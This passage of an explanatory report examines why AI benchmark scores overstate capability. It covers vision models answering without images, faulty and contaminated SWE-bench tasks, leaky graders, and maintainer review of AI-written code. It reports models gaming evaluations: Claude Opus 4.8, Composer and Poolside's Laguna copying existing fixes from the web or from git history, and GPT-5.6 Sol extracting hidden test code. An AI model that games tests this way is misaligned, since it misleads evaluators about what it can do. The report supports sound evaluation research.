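The correction is larger when questions have fewer options. On yes/no questions, the same two scores give (60 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50), or 33%. Random guessing would get 50% of these questions right, which is a mirage score of 62.5% if the model gets 80% with images. Asadi and colleagues used a version of VQA-RAD that consists entirely of yes/no questions, which probably explains in part why the figures for medical benchmarks are high.

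For three of the benchmarks, the study gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. The table shows the mirage score calculated from these counts, with and without the correction. Chance accuracy is 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which the study describes as having four.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
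|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
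| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average mirage score in the table is 63%, or 47% after the correction. The models still get a lot right without the images, but less than you would expect from the headline range of 70% to 80%.

The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM it got 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from different runs than the claim. The prompt can also affect accuracy. Naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which the researchers take as a sign of contamination.

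### Guessing or pretending

A tester can remove an image with or without telling the model. In what Asadi and colleagues call guess mode, the tester tells the model in the prompt that the image is missing and asks for its best guess. In mirage mode, the tester removes the image without changing the question or mentioning that the image is missing.

They found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 subject categories, guess mode did better in five, and they tied in two. Benchmark builders often use guess mode to find and remove questions that don't need the image. If a model can answer more of these questions than it does when asked to guess, some of them will stay in the benchmark.

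The researchers suggest that the model works differently in the two modes, and that it can exploit hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image. They acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour without looking inside the model. A simpler possibility is that telling a model the image is missing makes it more cautious or changes how it reasons about the options. In either case, testers should try both modes and report the higher score.

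Refusals can also make a removal control misleading. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank ones. Three models' accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 8.5 points, while GPT-4o's fell from 83.2% to 55.3%. The researchers call GPT-4o's drop the strongest evidence of visual grounding, meaning that a model bases its answers on the image, but they also report that it was largely due to refusals. Declining to interpret a blank X-ray is the right behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on a real one. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

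### Filtering out the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. The tester first runs every model in a comparison on the whole benchmark with the images removed, without telling the models that images are missing. The tester then deletes every question that at least one model got right, and scores all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. In an optional extra step, the tester trains a text-only model on the deleted questions to find further patterns, and removes any other questions that model can answer.

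The researchers ran the basic version with three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removes about three quarters of each benchmark, including many good questions. Suppose that a benchmark had no textual clues and that three models guessed independently. With five options, the chance that at least one of them guesses right is 1 − 0.8³, so the filter would still delete 49% of the questions. With four options, it would delete 58%. Real models tend to make the same guesses, which lowers these figures, but some of the deleted questions are still good ones. Adding models makes the problem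 worse, and with ten independent guessers the filter would delete 94% of a four-option benchmark.

The accuracy on the remaining questions is hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. If one of these models ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score zero. The drop from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore reflects both the removal of questions that models answered correctly without the image and the selection of questions whose text misled the model. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are good only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

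Even those comparisons are less reliable because they use fewer questions. The researchers report that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points on 428 questions, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.0 points on 514 questions. Both changes could easily be luck, since the margin of error on such differences is about 6 points, or a little over 4 if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

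In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues had already seen another problem with filtering. Deleting all the false statements that contain the word "no" leaves the word mostly in true and possibly true ones, so it becomes a new clue. They thought it might be better to balance the clues across the labels than to delete the questions.

### Does the model look when it has the image?

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the results show that something is "deeply wrong". He concludes that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. But a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who can guess a diagnosis from the patient's history still looks at the scan.

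In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested the same objection for text. They took inference questions that a simple or partly blinded model had answered correctly and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. A model that looked only at the unchanged part would keep its old answer and fail. On 600 such questions, the language model RoBERTa got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of change. It got 42% for the eighth, where the right answer changed from "possibly true" to "definitely true". Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high score on partial input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, not proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets and found that models do sometimes rely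 on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The Mirage study's own figures partly support the objection. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA was 36.7 points higher with the images than without them, so the images must have changed its answers to at least 36.7% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. When a model gets a question right both with and without the image, it's unclear whether it used the image, because its score would be the same either way.

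To find out whether a model uses an image, a tester has to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), with nine systems and 2,575 yes/no decisions about chest X-rays. They covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding, covered an area of the same size elsewhere, or swapped in another patient's X-ray with the same finding. A model that uses the image properly should often change its answer when the marked area is covered, but rarely when an irrelevant area is covered.

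Six of the nine systems take both images and text. Four, including GPT-5, used the image. One, LLaVA-Med-7B, ignored it and answered yes almost every time. The sixth, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its answers about as often when the researchers covered an irrelevant area as when they covered the marked one, but they tested this on only 25 cases. Of the other three systems, two accept only text and one is a simple classifier that uses only image features.

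Accuracy did not show which systems used the image. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, scored 60.1%, ahead of MedGemma-1.5-4B, which uses the image and scored 55.3%. The best system, Gemma-4-26B, beat the text-only model by only 5.7 points on the cases they had in common.

The four models that used the image relied on it more for some findings and X-ray views than for others. Covering the marked area changed 24.5% of GPT-5's correct answers overall and half of those about an enlarged heart. For a partly collapsed lung, three of the four models changed none of their answers. Gemma-4-26B changed 73.0% of its answers on X-rays taken from back to front, but 25.1% on those taken from front to back, which are often portable X-rays of sicker patients.

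However, a model that keeps its answer may still have looked at the image. Only 48.3% of the marked areas fully contained the evidence, so the finding was often still visible after the researchers covered the area. The main radiologist changed only 23.1% of correct answers, and a second radiologist changed none. The patient swap has a similar weakness, because a perfect reader would give the same answer to two X-rays that show the same finding. Lotfinia and colleagues note that it would be useful to also swap in an X-ray without the finding.

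In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict this label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. On VQA-RAD, with closely matched pairs of questions, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers was right about 60% of the time. This suggests that a model's internal activity differs according to how much the image affected its answer.

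The labels are only a proxy, since a model may analyse an image carefully and still give the answer it would have given without it. Another probe reached 96% or more by comparing the model's activity with and without the image. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers recorded the activity with the model's answer included, and the label itself depends on how similar the two answers are. They also hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model builds internally, but say this needs to be tested with experiments on the models' internal workings.

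Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training lets a model ignore images. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answers. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

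Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the image. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. The two models would also score about the same on a benchmark made of such questions.

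Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. The gain in accuracy from adding the image ranged from 1.2 points in one domain to 77.3 in another, so a score measures vision well in the second domain but hardly at all in the first.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to say when an image was blank or didn't match the question. On their own test, the models had answered 45.0% to 88.2% of questions about such images as if the images were valid. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%, but four versions of one model also wrongly declined 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images. On MMStar, an outside benchmark not used in the training, the rate of mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed within one point of the original model's. The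 usual MMStar score would not have shown whether a model could notice that its image was missing.

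## Can a score rise without the capability it names?

A benchmark score can rise because a model has become better at the task, but also because the testers removed faulty questions, or because the model saw the answers in training or found them during the test. All of these have happened with SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks whose history researchers have documented unusually well.

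### From a bug fix to a test question

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task starts from a reported problem that somebody has since fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then grade the change, and the model must pass all of them. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

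Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other good ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A form for choosing dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year, and the person who reported the bug asked only that the form stop crashing. The hidden test passes only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer could also stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the form already does with other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

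OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and worried that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three per task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It then worked with the makers of SWE-bench to choose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

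GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset. The subset had a smaller share of long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as you'd expect if the screening had removed tasks that no model could pass.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes even the new benchmark as limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. OpenAI also warned from the start that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

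### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

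In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. One test looks for a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covers only one of three problems that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

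The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose to audit because a model had trouble with them. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit was also much better suited to finding false fails than false passes, because a task whose tests are too weak to catch a wrong solution looks solved and would rarely have been chosen.

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added a setting with this name. The model had apparently learned this in training and used it to meet the unstated requirement.

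OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over 15 turns of conversation. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

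A faulty test and a leaked answer can therefore make a benchmark measure memorization. A model can pass a fair task without having seen the fix, but when a task has an unstated requirement, a model that has memorized the fix has a large advantage over an equally skilled model that hasn't.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation in July 2026. By then, scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

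In the audit, an automated filter first read the task descriptions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and study the project's code, which sometimes makes clear a detail missing from the description. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before consulting the automated analysis, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% falls between these figures. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

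The faults fell into four main groups, which affect scores in different ways.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | False fails |
| Underspecified description | The description omits requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | False fails |
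| Misleading description | The description points to behaviour that the tests reject | False fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of what the description asks for | False passes |

The agents judged low-coverage tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put it at 9.4%. If you subtract these from the totals, the other three faults affect roughly 23% to 25% of the tasks. A model that failed all of those tasks and passed the rest would score between 75% and 77%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 26 of the affected tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. We can't tell from the score alone whether it guessed the missing details, worked them out from the surrounding code or knew the original fix.

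### Looking up the answer

Models usually take these tests with tools and sometimes with internet access. Since the projects are public and the bugs are already fixed, a model may be able to find the fix during the test. Researchers call this a form of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it in the intended way.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happened. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's model running at maximum effort, without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the auditor found that the model had found the existing fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, the model had searched the project's stored history, which still included later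 changes in Cursor's copies of the tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix.

Jain then repeated the test in a stricter harness, which hid the stored history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

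Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for 63% of the tasks it passed, which account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Its score fell by only 14.1 points when it could no longer look fixes up, so it must have solved most of these tasks without the lookup. It either worked out a fix or remembered one from training, and no harness can remove memorized fixes. Some of the 14.1 points may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

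The effect also changes comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 Max led GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting by 13.4 points in the ordinary harness but only 7.6 in the strict one.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with other model developers and prefers its own benchmark. But its own model, Composer, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't consider Composer's ordinary score reliable. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Models tried to find the fix more often when Jain's team told them to keep working without stopping.

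The Center for AI Safety also found models looking for existing fixes during its SWE-bench Pro runs, and changed its copy of the benchmark to prevent this. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports a similar case at Poolside, another company that sells models. Over one weekend of training, a version of its Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks did not jump, and found that it had been copying fixes from the stored history. After they removed the history, it searched for solutions online. Neither group repeated Cursor's comparison of the two harnesses, so their findings support its account of the behaviour but not its estimate of the size of the effect.

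Poolside also tried telling the model not to use existing solutions. In early tests, the model made fewer attempts to use them but still made some. It is sometimes hard to decide what such a rule should forbid. In a computer graphics task from another benchmark, a model found a public program for a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues note that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important programming skill. A tester measuring performance in ordinary work might allow such borrowing, but one testing whether the model can devise a solution would have to forbid it.

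### What grader errors do to a score

Suppose that a model truly solves a share s of the tasks. The score then depends on how often the grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones:

observed pass rate = s(1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s)(false-pass rate)

The first part counts the right answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones.

Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's graders make mistakes. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The corresponding figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

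Putting the SWE-bench Pro rates into the formula gives

observed pass rate = 0.76s + 0.085(1 − s) = 0.085 + 0.675s

The grader would give 8.5% to a model that solved nothing and 76% to one that solved everything. A model that truly solved 26% of the tasks would get the correct score, but only because the grader's two kinds of error would cancel out. The grader would overrate models that solved fewer tasks than that and underrate models that solved more. A real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.75 points.

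A score of 80.3% would require s to be 106%, which is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong for the model that got this score. The simplest explanation is that its false-fail rate was below 24%. This would happen if the model remembered or looked up the original fix, which the tests accept by design, or if it was good at guessing what the project's programmers would do. A score above 76% is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't prove that the model cheated.

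Datacurve's percentages also may not be the rates the formula needs, which are the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calculates its error rates this way. In its tests, a faulty mathematics grader accepted 83.2% of the wrong answers, often because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. If Datacurve calculated its figures of 24% and 8.5% this way, the graders cannot have misjudged more than 24% of all attempts. But VentureBeat also reports that they misjudged roughly a third. The two figures add up to 32.5%, so they may be shares of all attempts.

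In that case, if half the attempts passed, the share truly solved would be 50 + 24 − 8.5, or 65.5%. The graders would have rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct solutions, a false-fail rate of 37%, and the highest honest score would be about 63% instead of 76%.

The sample is also small, because the 900 attempts on each benchmark cover only 30 tasks, and an overly strict test is likely to reject many good solutions to the same task. If each task counts as one observation, the margin of error on the 24% is about 15 points either way. The highest honest score could then be anywhere from about 61% to 91%, even if Datacurve's definitions match the formula.

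Finally, the estimates depend on the judgement of whoever decides which solutions are correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that one set of tests had accepted and a larger set had rejected. The researchers first classed 68.84% of them as truly wrong, but the share fell to 47.57% as they refined their rules over several rounds, because some programs had been rejected by faulty additional tests or for other reasons.

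### Do the error rates carry over from one model to another?

Aggarwal and Hu provide evidence that some benchmark tests reject reasonable solutions. They gave two language models the task descriptions and hidden tests, and asked whether the tests would do this. On a set of tasks with known answers, held back to check the method, the method flagged 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

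On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best publicly submitted systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements the judges had objected to, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Loosening any test will let more solutions through, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed solutions then passed, most of them on five tasks. When the model was free to leave those tests alone, it did so every time. That choice was not fully independent of the judges' verdicts, because the model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the two judges.

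If every newly accepted solution were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 systems would change rank. These gains are upper limits, since a loosened test may accept incorrect solutions. But the largest gain is almost twice the smallest, so applying a single false-fail rate to every system would not correct all the scores.

False passes also have a large effect. *SWE-ABS*, a study cited by Aggarwal and Hu, added stronger tests to SWE-benchVerified. About 20% of the top 30 systems' solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and all 30 systems changed rank. Even a correct solution may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) studied this separate question by having project maintainers review code that had passed.

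Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately faulty answers through the official graders. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the graders for 6 of the 66 tasks accepted a corrupted result. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the checks for 57 of the 146 tasks were too weak. In 24 of these, a model that did nothing would pass the part of the check that compares databases. *Veritas* also describes a grader for a gene-analysis task that lets a model name extra genes without penalty.

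False fails are easily mistaken for a model's own failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects that its team found while building and checking a new set of programming tasks. Of these, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. The team had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Testing with new questions

Another way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. A model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. In 2024, Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. It wrote about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

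The main difficulty is telling whether a model scores lower on new questions because it had memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. One solution is to also test a model that cannot have seen the old questions, for example because its training ended before they appeared. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while the older model scores 60% and 55%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests the new questions are harder, which leaves only about 7 of the recent model's 12 points to explain. This estimate is rough, because harder questions may not lower both models' scores by the same amount. The sets also have to be large enough, since even with 1,000 questions in each, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.5 points for a model that scores around 80%.

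DeepSWE applies part of this idea to programming. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in 91 active projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix for a model to remember or look up. The models work without internet access, and the graders check what the code does rather than how it is written. These choices address most of the faults in SWE-bench, at least until the tasks or their solutions enter training data.

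DeepSWE's long tasks aren't matched to those of SWE-bench Pro. If a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 50% on DeepSWE, the 30-point gap may come from contamination, harder tasks, better graders or all three. DeepSWE also has only 113 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could move a score of 50% by about 9 points either way.

### Three time horizons for one model

Testers who know that a model cheated on an attempt still have to decide how to count that attempt. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On METR's standard harness, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In some attempts Sol obtained information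 about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

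The results can differ so much because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five attempts that involved cheating.

METR's standard method is to count cheating attempts as failures. This is sensible if the aim is to credit only work that the model did as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating. Opus 4.8, after all, could still solve many SWE-bench Pro tasks when it was unable to look up the fixes. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it never showed it could do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. None of the three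 methods corrects for cheating that METR didn't detect.

How METR counts the cheating also determines how Sol compares with other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and The Decoder notes that Sol comes out either slightly below that or far above it.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks, basing this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

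## Does passing the test mean that the work is usable?

A model can solve a benchmark task honestly, satisfy a grader that works as designed, and still produce work that its user has to redo. The tests in SWE-bench check how a program behaves after a change. The program's maintainers also have to read the change and build on it later, so they care whether it is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone.

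### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these two standards. It asked four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all tools for programmers. The changes came from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each change, a maintainer decided whether to merge it (add it to the project) or ask for more work, and gave the main reason.

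The maintainers didn't know where each change came from. The researchers had mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged for the same tasks, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% ready, so many of the rejections were probably over final details on which maintainers differ.

METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's result by it:

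adjusted score = share merged ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 50%. The adjustment assumes that reviewers who reject about a third of sound human work would reject the same share of sound AI work. It is exact only if they are equally strict with both and never accept a bad change. The rejection rate for human work is also uncertain, because it is based on 47 changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A merge rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score from 42% to 62%, and the published confidence intervals don't allow for this.

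On average, the benchmark score was 24.2 points higher than the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. Together, these gaps imply the following averages for the five models.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Relative to the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

By these averages, about four in ten of the changes that passed the tests would fail review even after the adjustment. METR puts the share at "roughly half".

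The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or that maintainer is unusually strict. The standard error on the overall gap, 2.7 points, accounts for chance differences between code changes but not for the choice of maintainers.

The researchers also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. They checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests rejected a valid change. But they didn't choose these tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the tests rejected a larger share of valid changes overall than in this small check, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

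### Why maintainers turned changes down

Some rejections were for code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. SWE-bench's tests aren't designed to measure this, and no ordinary unit test would catch badly organised code that works. Other changes were rejected because they broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported problem at all. These are ordinary false passes, and stronger tests could catch many of them.

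The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes from it that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. A user would probably find a change with only quality problems easier to repair than one that doesn't work, although both count as rejections.

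The study's finding about progress over time is much weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When the researchers included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the score. The data therefore don't establish whether the gap is growing.

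METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standard. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which partly favoured the models, but they also lacked the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress to close even large gaps quickly.

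### Which deliverable do experts prefer?

SWE-bench tasks are small. The human solutions in the maintainer study changed about 17 lines of code on average. Some newer benchmarks instead have people grade whole pieces of professional work.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and international standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

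To score a model on the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without labels, and say which is better or whether they are equal. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch in September 2025, with 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

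Preferring one deliverable to another is different from judging whether either is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at GPT-5's deliverables from the tasks it had lost. The experts rated about 29% of these deliverables as unfit for use, including about 3% that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They thought another 23% were better than the professional's work, and nearly half were acceptable but weaker. If a model lost 60 of 100 comparisons and its losses had the same mix, about 17 of the 100 deliverables would be unfit for use, far fewer than its headline score of 40% would suggest.

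But users don't know in advance which deliverables are unfit, so they have to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time this takes. Suppose that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

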